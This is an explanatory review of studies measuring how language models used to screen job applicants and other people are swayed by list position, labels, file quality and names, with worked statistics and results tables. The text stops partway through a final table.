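# How list order, file format and names change the way language models screen and rank people

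## How language models screen candidates and how their consistency is tested

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Employers and recruiting-software companies now use them to read job applications, and researchers have also tried them on loan files and claims for aid. In each case, the model receives a file about a person (a résumé, a credit record or a written claim) and returns a judgement of that person, the candidate.

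A model's judgement of a candidate should stay the same when nothing about the candidate's merit changes. Researchers test this by altering something irrelevant and comparing the outputs. An order effect is a change in the model's choice caused by a candidate's position in a list. A format effect is a change in its judgement caused by the file's layout or writing style, and a name effect is a change caused by the name alone.

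### From prompt to verdict

A screening prompt, the text given to the model, usually contains instructions, something about the job, and one or more files. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), an audit of fourteen models, used a short prompt. It told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should advance to a phone screen. It then gave the firm, job title, location and posting date, followed by the candidate's profile. The prompt had no list of duties or scoring guide, so any standard the model used to judge the candidate had to come from its training.

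To produce an answer, the model calculates a score for every word or word-piece that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the final pick. If only "yes" and "no" are in play, and "yes" leads by a margin d, then at temperature T:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If the score for "yes" is 0.1 higher than the score for "no", a model at temperature 1 answers "yes" about 52.5% of the time. If a different name on the file makes the score for "yes" 0.1 lower instead, the figure drops to 47.5%, a change that would take hundreds of repeats to notice. At temperature 0 the model always gives the answer with the higher score, so the same shift turns a reliable "yes" into a reliable "no". The shift wouldn't change the answer for a file where "yes" had a large lead. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes answers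 nearly repeatable, though rounding differences in the hardware can still change a close one. Repeatable answers aren't necessarily consistent, because a model can give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt but a different answer when the name changes.

Language models usually screen candidates through one of four tasks. In a single-file judgement, the model sees one candidate and either gives a score or answers yes or no. In a side-by-side judgement, it sees two or more candidates in one prompt and either picks one of two or ranks a list.

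Designers have an incentive to rank candidates in a list because it can take far fewer calls to the model. For a hundred candidates, judging each file separately takes 100 calls and comparing every pair takes 4,950, while ranking them in a list takes one if the files fit into the prompt. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, point out that judging files one at a time also makes the model reread the job posting for every candidate, without seeing how the candidates compare. But models sometimes neglect documents in the middle of a long prompt, and according to Du and Liu, list ranking often does worse than simpler methods unless the list is very short.

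Candidates in a list also need labels, because the model answers with "A", "B" or a number instead of printing a whole résumé. It may favour a particular label regardless of which candidate has it. Du and Liu call this token bias and distinguish it from position bias, another term for the order effect. A test that always labels the first candidate "A" cannot separate the two biases.

In retrieval, a language model instead turns the job posting and each file into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the software ranks the files by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the posting's. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, a posting at (3, 4) and a file at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.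 A file at (0, 5) would have a similarity of 20/25, or 0.80, and rank lower. The software encodes each file separately, so the order of the files does not affect the similarities, but a candidate's name can, because it is part of the encoded text.

### Older scoring software and the figures on adoption

Software scored job applicants long before chatbots existed. Du and Liu describe its development from probability models to neural networks that compare the wording of résumés and job postings, and then to systems that learn from records of who applied where. These programs typically give each candidate a match score, which the order of the input normally doesn't affect. A general-purpose language model takes instructions in plain language and can read all the candidates at once. This makes it easy to use, but it also means the order of the candidates can affect the results.

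Screening tools that use language models are already on the market. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) names LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which draws partly on OpenAI's models, and a feature of the recruiting platform Greenhouse that scores applicants against required and "nice-to-have" qualifications. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that recruiters paste résumés into ordinary chatbots without their employer's approval, which surveys of company policy would miss.

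How common is all this? The published figures are hard to reconcile. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) puts the share of US employers that use AI screening tools at 90%. Castleman and colleagues repeat a similar number with the word "allegedly" attached. Yet when SHRM, the US association for human-resources staff, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, only 39% had AI anywhere in their HR departments and 27% had it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had it somewhere in HR. SHRM's "recruiting" also takes in interview scheduling and the placing of job ads, so the share that screens with AI may well be lower than 27%. (SHRM gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.)

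Polls by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé-writing tools, give higher figures. In *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, Bramwell (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 79% used AI somewhere in their hiring and 35% used it to screen or rank applications. In another Resume Genius poll, of 1,500 hiring managers and team members, the figures were 87% and 58%. The 23-point difference in screening or ranking between two polls by the same company suggests that the results depend heavily on who is asked and how.

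Company size explains part of the spread. Large firms adopt AI more often and also receive more applications, so the share of applicants screened by AI may be well above the share of employers who use it. The larger problem is that none of these figures separates language models from older scoring software. Stanford HAI's own research, which followed 3.4 million applicants through one vendor's system, describes the tools only as machine-learning models that label each application "recommend" or "do not recommend". The surveys show that automated screening is common, especially at large companies, but they give no usable percentage for screening by language models.

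### Swapping the name

Experiments that vary applicants' names predate language models. Economists had long wanted to know whether employers treat equally qualified Black and white applicants differently. Ordinary employment data could not settle the question, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. In a correspondence audit, researchers write the applications themselves and assign the names at random.

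Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to over 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctively Black and white first names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that respondents did not readily associate with a race. They usually sent four résumés to each ad, two stronger and two weaker, and put a Black-sounding name on one of the stronger résumés and one of the weaker ones. Applicants with white-sounding names needed about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with Black-sounding names needed about 15. Gao and colleagues restate this gap in callback rates as roughly 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%.

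In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, sending 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points. Some later work, including that of Gao and colleagues, gives the gap as 1.6 points. That figure may come from one of the paper's regression tables, where it is the gap for a baseline applicant (a man under 40 with no club membership listed, among other things). The average gap of 2.1 points is the fairer comparison for a language model.

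The experiment is cleaner in one respect when it tests models instead of employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés to each ad and rely on randomisation to even out the differences over thousands of applications. A fresh call to a model carries over nothing from the previous prompt, so the tester can submit an identical file under both names and compare the decisions. If the decisions differ, the two files form a discordant pair, and the name is the only thing in the prompt that could have caused the difference. However, a name can suggest social class or age as well as race.

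### Swapping the order, and why one swap is not enough

The order experiment changes only the order of the files in the prompt. With two candidates, the tester runs the prompt once with File A first and once with File B first. A model that judges only the contents should pick the same file both times.

When a model compares two files side by side, merit, name and order all affect its choice at once. Suppose File A is slightly stronger than File B, one file has the name Greg and the other Jamal, and the tester runs each version of the prompt many times at a temperature above 0. The percentages below are invented. Each is the chance that the model picks File A, starting at 50% and adding 10 points for File A's merit. It then rises by 5 points if File A has the name Greg or falls by 5 if it has the name Jamal, and rises by 20 if File A comes first or falls by 20 if it comes second.

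| Name on File A | Place of File A | Model picks File A | Model picks Greg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | first | 85% | 85% |
| Greg | second | 45% | 45% |
| Jamal | first | 75% | 25% |
| Jamal | second | 35% | 65% |

Averaged over all four rows, the model picks File A 60% of the time, Greg 55% of the time, and the first candidate listed 70% of the time. If merit, name and order had no effect, each figure would be 50%, so the differences from 50% measure the three effects separately.

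Running only half of this test can give a misleading result. A tester who swaps the names between the files but always lists Greg second has only the two middle rows, where Greg wins 35% of the time, which wrongly suggests that the model favours Jamal. Always listing Greg first gives 75%, which correctly shows that the model favours Greg but overstates the size of the name effect fivefold. A tester who swaps the order but leaves Greg's name on File A gets 65% and can't tell how much of that is due to File A being the better file.

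Setting the temperature to 0 can hide the effects of merit and name. The model then always gives its likelier answer, so the four rows would read File A, File B, File A, File B. The first-listed candidate wins each time, even though merit and name still affect the probabilities behind those answers. Testers therefore need many pairs of files, some close in merit and some far apart, as well as all four combinations.

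Castleman and colleagues start from a résumé that meets a job's requirements and add or remove up to three relevant qualifications, so they know which candidate is better. To compare names, they reword a copy of the résumé without changing its qualifications. They shuffle the order at random, which over many pairs keeps it from distorting the comparison between groups but does not measure the size of the order effect. In some tests they also let the model decline to choose, which is the right answer when two candidates are equal but is impossible in a forced choice.

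### Putting a number on the difference

The percentages in the example are selection shares. A selection share is the number of times the model picks a candidate, group or place in the list, divided by the number of times that option could have been picked. The benchmark is 50% for two equal candidates and 10% for ten.

For yes-or-no tasks, the appropriate measure is the callback gap, which is one group's rate of "yes" minus the other's, in percentage points. When the files come in matched pairs, only the discordant pairs, in which one file gets a "yes" and the other doesn't, show a difference between the groups. If, in 1,000 pairs, the white name alone gets a "yes" 60 times and the Black name alone 40 times, the gap is (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2 points, about what Kline and colleagues found among employers. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use to judge whether such a difference could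 be due to chance, gives (|60 − 40| − 1)²/(60 + 40) = 3.61, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A thousand pairs can therefore be too few to confirm a gap as large as the one found among employers.

A gap of zero can also occur when names affect decisions. Fifty discordant pairs in each direction would cancel out, even though the name decided the outcome in a hundred cases. Similarly, in the study by Kline and colleagues, companies treated men and women equally on average, but some favoured men and others favoured women.

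For ranked lists, the simplest measure is the change in rank. If a model ranks a file 2nd when the prompt lists it first and 5th when the prompt lists it last, the change in list order has lowered the file's rank by three places.

Scores come on different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. The result is Cohen's d. Averages of 7.4 and 7.2 with a spread of 0.8 give a d of 0.25. Cohen's h does a comparable job for two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

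h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

By convention, 0.2 is small for either measure, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the invented example, File A's 60% against the expected 50% gives an h of 0.20. The contact rates of Kline and colleagues give about 0.05. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates of roughly 9.7% and 6.5% give about 0.12, which is less than small by this convention. But at those rates, applicants with Black-sounding names had to send about 15 résumés to get one callback, while applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10.

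## Experiments that swap the order of two or three candidates

One of the larger measurements of the order effect comes from an experiment about gender. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs from the matching profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Thirteen of the models had written the material, which consisted of ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. Each pair of CVs went to the model twice, with the names swapped between the CVs the second time. Rozado drew a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each pair and kept it for both runs. The 30,800 prompts produced 30,690 usable answers.

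The models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Individually, 21 of the 22 models favoured the first candidate by more than chance would explain. The exception, Google's gemini-2.0-flash-thinking, favoured the second.

Rozado swapped the names but kept the CVs in the same order, so his experiment can't show whether a CV that wins when listed first would lose when listed second. The models chose the first candidate in 63.5% of randomly drawn pairs. If order had no effect, that share should be close to 50%, because chance puts the better CV first about half the time. Each model judged 700 pairs, and luck would seldom put the better CV first in more than 54% of them.

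Rozado also used these answers to measure gender preference. The models chose the candidate with a female name 56.9% of the time, and all 22 models favoured female names. Women were chosen more often than men in all 70 professions, though for carpenters the difference was too small to rule out chance. The difference tended to be larger in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48).

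Since each name came first in half of the prompts, the two averages are enough to work out how order and gender combined. Let w₁ be the woman's winning rate when she came first and w₂ her winning rate when she came second. When she came second, the first-listed man won whenever she didn't, which gives two equations:

(w₁ + w₂) / 2 = 0.569

(w₁ + 1 − w₂) / 2 = 0.635

The solution is w₁ = 0.704 and w₂ = 0.434, so a woman listed first won about 70% of the time. Although the models favoured women overall, a man listed first won about 57% of the time.

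Rozado reports a Cohen's h of 0.55 for order and 0.28 for gender. These values compare the winning share with the losing share (63.5% with 36.5% for order). Comparing the winning share with 50% instead roughly halves them, to 0.27 and 0.14.

When the models scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the gap between men and women nearly vanished. An earlier version of the paper, Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), reports averages of 8.65 for women and 8.61 for men (Cohen's d = 0.09), with no significant gap for any individual model. This is compatible with the result for pairs, because a slight preference that barely affects scores can still change many forced choices between nearly equal candidates.

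Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" for the man and "Candidate B" for the woman. Candidate A won 52.3% of the time, with twelve models significantly favouring A and two favouring B. When he then alternated the labels between the genders, the models chose men and women equally often, so the small advantage came from the letter. This is the token bias that Du and Liu describe. Without the second test, removing the names would have seemed to turn a preference for women into a slight preference for men.

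Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share of the choices to 58.9%. Adding pronouns ("he/him" or "she/her") after one of the two names raised that candidate's share to 53.0%, and this helped men as well as women.

All the CVs came from similar prompts and were close in quality, so the experiment can't show whether the effects would shrink between candidates who differ more. Rozado acknowledges this limit but adds that employers choosing among finalists often compare candidates who are about this similar.

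### Mortgages, admissions, layoffs and evictions

Rozado (2026) later extended the design beyond hiring in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. Rozado had 20 models choose between two people in 24 kinds of decision. The chosen person gained something in twelve of them, such as a mortgage, a university place, a promotion or asylum, and lost something in the other twelve, such as a job, a rented home or the right to stay in the country. Language models again wrote the documents, and Rozado ran each pair twice, swapping the genders the second time.

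In the favourable decisions, the models picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time and the woman 56.4% of the time, over nearly 24,000 choices. The same two equations imply that a woman listed first won 63.6% of the time and a man listed first won 50.8% of the time. Order and gender mattered about equally here, whereas order mattered about twice as much as gender in the CV experiment. The two studies used different models and different documents, so the difference is hard to attribute to any one cause. These files also stated the person's gender, and the women's share fell to 54.1% without that line.

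When experiments varied ethnicity instead of gender, the candidate listed first had a similar advantage in favourable decisions, but ethnicity itself hardly mattered. White candidates won slightly less often when the file stated each person's ethnicity, and the groups won about equally often when only the names suggested it.

In the unfavourable decisions, the order effect was much weaker or absent, and the models picked women 48.7% of the time. If models chose the first-listed person in favourable decisions because they tend to answer with the first name in the prompt, they would also tend to pick the first-listed tenant for eviction. If they did so because being listed first makes a person look better, they would tend to evict the second-listed tenant. Rozado reports neither pattern. Both tendencies may be present and cancel out, or the order effect may depend on how good the files look.

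### Strong files and weak files

The second possibility has some experimental support. In *Fragile Preferences* (2025), Yin, Vardi and Choudhary varied both the quality and the order of the files. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's Llama 3 8B. These are small models from 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to systems on sale in 2026.

GPT-4o-mini wrote résumés for mechanical engineers, registered nurses, journalists and real estate agents in four quality tiers: Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak. Within each tier, the researchers looked for two résumés close enough that the model did not consistently choose the same one. They ran every comparison in both orders and with each name on each résumé. They told the model to answer with only the stronger candidate's name.

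With two candidates of the same gender and the temperature at 1, the models picked the first-listed candidate this often:

| Tier | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models tended to favour the first-listed candidate (primacy) among the Best résumés and the last-listed candidate (recency) among the Mediocre and Weak ones. They differed only in the Good tier, where Llama 3 8B favoured the first candidate and the other two models favoured the last.

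In three of the four résumé tiers, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position at least 97% of the time: the first for the Best résumés and the second for the Mediocre and Weak ones. Averaging over the tiers hides most of this pattern. Across all comparisons, the model picked the first-listed candidate about 32% of the time, which looks like a moderate preference for the second position.

The pattern also fits Rozado's CV experiment, where GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, favoured the first candidate. His CVs averaged about 8.6 out of 10 on a scale where 8 meant "very good" and 9 "excellent", so they were probably closer to the Best tier than to the others. The prompts and files also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

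Résumés contain much besides quality that could influence a model, so Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with paint colours for a child's room, ranging from soft blues to black. They found the same general shift from preferring the first option to preferring the second as the colours became less suitable. They also gave the colour task to Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer and more capable model. At temperature 1, it picked the first of two attractive blues 91% of the time and the first of two near-blacks 2% of the time. A stronger model can evidently have the same weakness, at least with colours, though they did not test it on the résumés.

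For comparisons of three résumés, they ran all six possible orders. The table shows how often each model picked the first, middle and last candidate at temperature 1, in per cent:

| Tier | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90 / 9 / 1 | 52 / 20 / 28 | 61 / 16 / 23 |
| Good | 8 / 86 / 6 | 29 / 47 / 24 | 48 / 15 / 37 |
| Mediocre | 2 / 92 / 6 | 6 / 36 / 58 | 9 / 38 / 52 |
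| Weak | 3 / 82 / 15 | 2 / 24 / 74 | 3 / 35 / 62 |

The first candidate again did best when the files were strongest and badly when they were weakest, although for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B the differences in the top two tiers were not statistically significant. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle candidate at least 82% of the time in the three lower tiers. Yin and colleagues call this a centrality bias and know of no similar bias in people.

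With three candidates, though, the middle one is also the second, and GPT-4o-mini had favoured the second of two candidates in the same tiers. It may have favoured the second slot rather than the middle, or even the heading "Candidate 2" above the file. The heading can't be the full explanation, because the colour prompts had no headings and GPT-4o-mini still chose the middle of three off-white paints 83% of the time.

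It is unclear why the effect of order depends on the candidates' quality. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with a standard learned from its training data, overrating options above the standard and underrating those below it. If it did this mainly with the first option, strong candidates would gain from being listed first and weak ones would lose. They concede that this doesn't easily explain the preference for the middle option.

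### How often the same candidate wins

Yin and colleagues also had each model compare men with women, using the same résumés. Each model judged 512 pairs in both orders, for a total of 1,024 comparisons. For each tier, the favoured position is the one the model picked more often when both candidates had the same gender. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favoured position 92.8% of the time when the candidates differed in gender and 93.6% of the time when they didn't.

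That figure puts a limit on how often the same candidate can have won in both orders. Suppose one file wins both times. It has then won once from the favoured position and once from the other, so the favoured position gets one of the two picks. If the winner changes with the order, the same position wins twice, and the favoured position gets either both picks or neither. Let k be the share of pairs in which the same file won both times. The favoured position's share of all picks is then at most

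k × ½ + (1 − k) × 1 = 1 − k/2

A share of 0.928 therefore means that k is at most 2 × (1 − 0.928) = 0.144. At most 14.4% of the pairs, about 74 out of 512, kept the same winner, and reversing the list changed the winner in at least 85.6%. A few of these changes may come from the randomness of temperature 1, but randomness alone would divide the picks evenly between the positions.

By the same formula, at most 31.4% of pairs can have kept the same winner with Claude 3 Haiku, which chose the favoured position 84.3% of the time. For Llama 3 8B, that rate is 72.3% in the paper's main text and 86.5% in an appendix. The higher figure matches the tier-by-tier results. The lower one results if the Good tier is counted as favouring second place, although the model favoured first place there. At 86.5%, at most 27% of pairs can have kept the same winner.

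These limits apply to résumés that the researchers selected because the model did not consistently prefer one of them. In an ordinary pool of applicants, some pairs would have an obvious winner, so order would decide fewer cases. Rozado drew his pairs at random within each profession. If reversing his pairs also produced a first-place share of 63.5%, the formula would allow up to 73% of them to keep the same winner, and order would decide at least 27%. His figure is the better guide to an unselected pair of similar applicants.

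The comparisons between men and women also show that an order effect can hide a name effect. In the Weak tier, GPT-4o-mini picked women exactly 50% of the time, but only because it always picked the second candidate and each gender was listed second half the time. In the Good tier, where order was less decisive, women won 40.6% of the time when listed first, while men won 6.2%.

Across all tiers, Cohen's h for GPT-4o-mini was 1.03 for order and 0.11 for gender, both measured against 50%. Order also had a larger effect than gender in the totals for the other two models. The one clear exception within a tier was Claude 3 Haiku with the Best résumés. It picked the first candidate 55% of the time, which could be chance, but picked the woman 71% of the time.

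### Whether order only breaks ties

Because the files in these experiments were so similar, one could object that order matters only when candidates are equally qualified. A model that rates two candidates equally still has to name one, and always naming the first doesn't give the employer a worse candidate. The candidate listed second might reasonably complain, but a coin toss would also leave someone disappointed.

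To test this, Yin and colleagues ran pairs in both orders equally often and counted each file's wins, first at temperature 0 and then at temperature 1. For a pair in which File B may be the preferred one, they distinguish three cases:

- A robust preference for File B means that B wins in both orders at temperature 0 and more than half the time at temperature 1.
- A fragile preference for File B means that the same position always wins at temperature 0, so each file gets half the wins, but B wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
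- Indifference means that each file gets half the wins at both temperatures.

A fragile preference and indifference therefore look identical at temperature 0. An invented example from the paper shows how the higher temperature separates them. Suppose the model values File A at 5 and File B at 5.1, and the first-listed file gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, the model picks File A when A is listed first (5.2 to 5.1) and File B when B is listed first (5.3 to 5). It would make the same choices if it valued the files equally and always broke ties in favor of the first one.

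Now let temperature 1 add a random amount ε to the first file's value, with every amount between −0.4 and 0.4 equally likely. That range is 0.8 wide. File A, when it comes first, wins if 5.2 + ε is at least 5.1, so ε must be −0.1 or more:

P(A wins when first) = (0.4 + 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.625

File B, when it comes first, wins if 5.3 + ε is at least 5, so ε must be −0.3 or more:

P(B wins when first) = (0.4 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.875

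File B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% of the time when it comes second. Its average over both orders is 62.5%, so the model prefers it. But an employer who runs the prompt once at temperature 0, with File A first, gets File A.

In this example, the order can reverse a preference only if the bonus exceeds the difference in value. If File B were worth 5.3, it would win in both orders at temperature 0, so the preference for it would be robust.

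Yin and colleagues then looked for fragile preferences in the three real models. For each of the 12 combinations of model and tier, they ran one pair of résumés 600 times at temperature 1. Some models favoured particular names, so they used two women's names that had shown little difference when compared with each other. In five of the 12 pairs, one résumé won significantly more often than the other. The widest margin was 66% to 34%, for Llama 3 8B in the Mediocre tier. Three were 57% to 43%, and the fifth was 54% to 46%.

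Twelve tests at the 5% level have nearly an even chance of producing at least one false positive, and the 54–46 result is weak enough to be one. The other four are too strong to dismiss as false positives. With the colours, eight of the 12 pairs showed a significant preference.

The remaining seven pairs of résumés don't all show indifference. A model that picks the same position every time gives each résumé exactly half the wins, even if it would rate one of them higher. In four of the seven, the model had picked the favoured position at least 99% of the time in the main experiment, so a test at temperature 1 could hardly detect a preference.

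Tie-breaking can't explain all of the order effect, since in some pairs the order reversed a preference that the model did have. It is less certain how much this matters to an employer, as the researchers did not check the model's preferences against an independent judgement of which candidate was better. Most of the preferences were also slight, which is expected because the researchers had looked for pairs without a consistent winner.

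A harder test uses files known to differ in quality. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) did this with 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding and removing qualifications as Castleman and colleagues had. They showed pairs in both orders to four newer models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-OSS-120B) and allowed ties as an answer.

All four models picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. Roy and colleagues put the increase at 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, those two models picked it less than half the time. If order only broke ties, it should have no effect on a model that could answer "tie", and the stronger résumé should be picked equally often in either position.

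Roy and colleagues also conclude that, for these two models, the weaker résumé was more likely to win when it came second. A share below 50% for the stronger résumé doesn't establish this, because some of the other answers may have been ties. The stronger résumé also wasn't always obvious, since the 15 experts who reviewed the material had an average agreement score of 81%. Even so, if a model picks the better candidate much more often in one order than in the other, the order is affecting its judgement of merit.

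The advantage of second place is the reverse of what Rozado found. Differences in quality might explain this, since Roy and colleagues' basic résumés only met the job requirements. But when the same models chose among four candidates, the strongest candidate did best in last place, even in the tests that added qualifications. Newer models don't all favor later places, either. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found a small advantage for first place when five other current models ranked four candidates.

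The effect varies in size as well as direction. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested twelve models on multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Swapping the answer options changed from 0% to 72.6% of a model's choices.

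## Experiments with long lists, unequal candidates and files judged in sequence

The experiments described so far gave models at most four candidates, most of them close in merit. A recruiter may have hundreds of applicants who differ widely, and a system that fills many vacancies may learn how its earlier choices turned out. Any of these conditions could make order matter more or less than it does between two similar candidates.

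### Lists of up to 640 options

The most detailed test of long lists doesn't involve hiring. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models a question and a numbered list of 5 to 160 options, exactly one of them correct. One task, built on the HotpotQA dataset, was to pick the passage relevant to a question. Another, built on hospital data from the MIMIC database, was to pick a diagnosis.

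Accuracy fell in every task as the number of options grew. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 95.3% with 5 options to 62.2% with 160, and that of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini fell from 88.0% to 28.7%. Alibaba's larger Qwen3-30B lost only 8 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98.5% of the MIMIC questions correctly with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Some of this decline occurs because longer lists contain more plausible wrong answers, regardless of their order.

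The position of the chosen options is more revealing. The correct answers were spread evenly over the list, so a model that ignored order and answered well would pick from each fifth of it about 20% of the time. With 160 MIMIC options, three of the models picked from each fifth this often, in per cent (the rows don't all add up to 100 because of rounding):

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
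|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 9 |

Llama 3.1 8B chose one of the last 96 options only 6% of the time, although about 60% of the correct answers were among them. Even if all those picks were right, the model would have found only a tenth of the correct answers in that part of the list.

Lin and colleagues numbered the options in reverse, from highest to lowest, to check for token bias, in this case a preference for low numbers. The models still picked mostly from the front of the list, so a preference for low numbers doesn't explain the pattern.

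They also kept the wrong options fixed and moved only the correct one. Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct option less often the later it came, and this effect grew with the length of the list. In a more detailed version, they first noted which wrong option the model rated highest when the correct answer was missing, then inserted the correct answer at different points. The model more often still chose that wrong option when the correct answer came late. Some stronger models recovered slightly when the correct answer was at the very end.

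These results concern fairly small models. The evidence for GPT-5.4 covers only accuracy, so it is unclear how much of its decline on long lists comes from order. Hiring also differs from a question with one right answer, since a pool of 160 applicants may contain a dozen good ones and the employer may want a shortlist of ten. The direction of the order effect may also be different in hiring. Rozado cites work by Puutio and Lin (2025) in which ChatGPT favoured the first résumé it processed, but in the four-candidate tests by Roy and colleagues, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

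Order can affect what a model writes as well as what it picks. Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, asked a range of models to describe every topic on a list and shuffled the list between runs. A topic's place affected the structure and coherence of the text, and some models rearranged the topics or left some out. The size of the effect varied by model and topic. The experiment didn't involve job applicants, but if the same happened with them, a recruiter who asked for a summary of each one could get a worse summary, or none, for some applicants because of their place in the list.

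### Proposed causes

Models have more trouble using long prompts, so length itself is an obvious possible explanation for the decline. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant filler without adding options. On HotpotQA, the filler barely hurt any of the three models and slightly helped two of them. On MIMIC, up to 7,520 extra tokens (words or word-pieces) lowered Phi-4-mini's score by at most 5.5 points. Going from 5 options to 160 adds about 18,000 tokens, over twice as many, but it lowered the same model's score by 76 points. The filler was one short passage repeated many times, which is probably easier to ignore than a plausible wrong answer. But making the wrong options wordier didn't consistently reproduce the decline either, so length alone doesn't explain it.

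A second proposal is that the models pick early options because those options receive the most attention. As a model processes each token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which sets how much that token contributes to the result. Earlier research linked uneven weights to the neglect of documents in the middle of a prompt. With 80 HotpotQA options, Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more of it to the later options, yet both picked mostly early ones.

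This rules out the simplest version of the proposal, in which the model picks whatever it attends to most. Attention could still play a role, because the weights show where information comes from but not how the model uses it. Lin and colleagues conclude that an early favourite becomes hard to displace, which fits their insertion tests. They present this as a description of the models' behaviour, not a full causal explanation.

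How a model was built and trained also seems to matter. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) compared models from the Llama and Qwen families in five languages, with 2,000 questions per language. Position effects depended mainly on the model and differed only slightly between languages, and a language's word order did not explain them. Telling the models about the positions didn't reliably help and sometimes made their answers worse. Two model families are too few to tell which feature of a model is responsible.

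There is better evidence that model size matters. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) covers multiple-choice questions and tasks with several documents, in five languages. It reports strong position effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and much weaker ones in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. "Thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed almost no position effects.

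That is the best evidence that the problem may fade as models improve, but it is hard to reconcile with the hiring experiments. Roy and colleagues found that several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked the stronger résumé far more often when it came second. A capable model can usually be sure of the answer to a multiple-choice question, but it can still be nearly undecided between two résumés. The benefit of thinking may also depend on how the model learned to do it. When Lin and colleagues merely asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step, its accuracy rose but its preference for early options hardly changed.

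### Picking the better candidate

If order has the most influence when a model is undecided, it matters how often models fail to tell candidates apart. Castleman and colleagues measured this with pairs of résumés that differed by one, two or three relevant qualifications. Two models wrote the résumés from 186 job descriptions. Nine models then judged the pairs and could decline to choose. Declining is correct when candidates are equal but counts as an error when they are not.

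The table gives their results in per cent. The first two columns of figures are averages across the two models that wrote the résumés. The column for worse candidates combines each model's overall error rate with the share of its errors that were wrong picks, so its figures are approximate. The last column covers only software-engineering jobs.

| Model | Picks better candidate, one qualification apart | Picks better candidate, three apart | Picks worse candidate, all unequal pairs | Declines equal pair |
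|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 77 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 82 | 2 | 96 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78 | 98 | 1 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79 | 97 | 2 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 98 | under 1 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55 | 92 | 2 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 99 | 1 | 98 |
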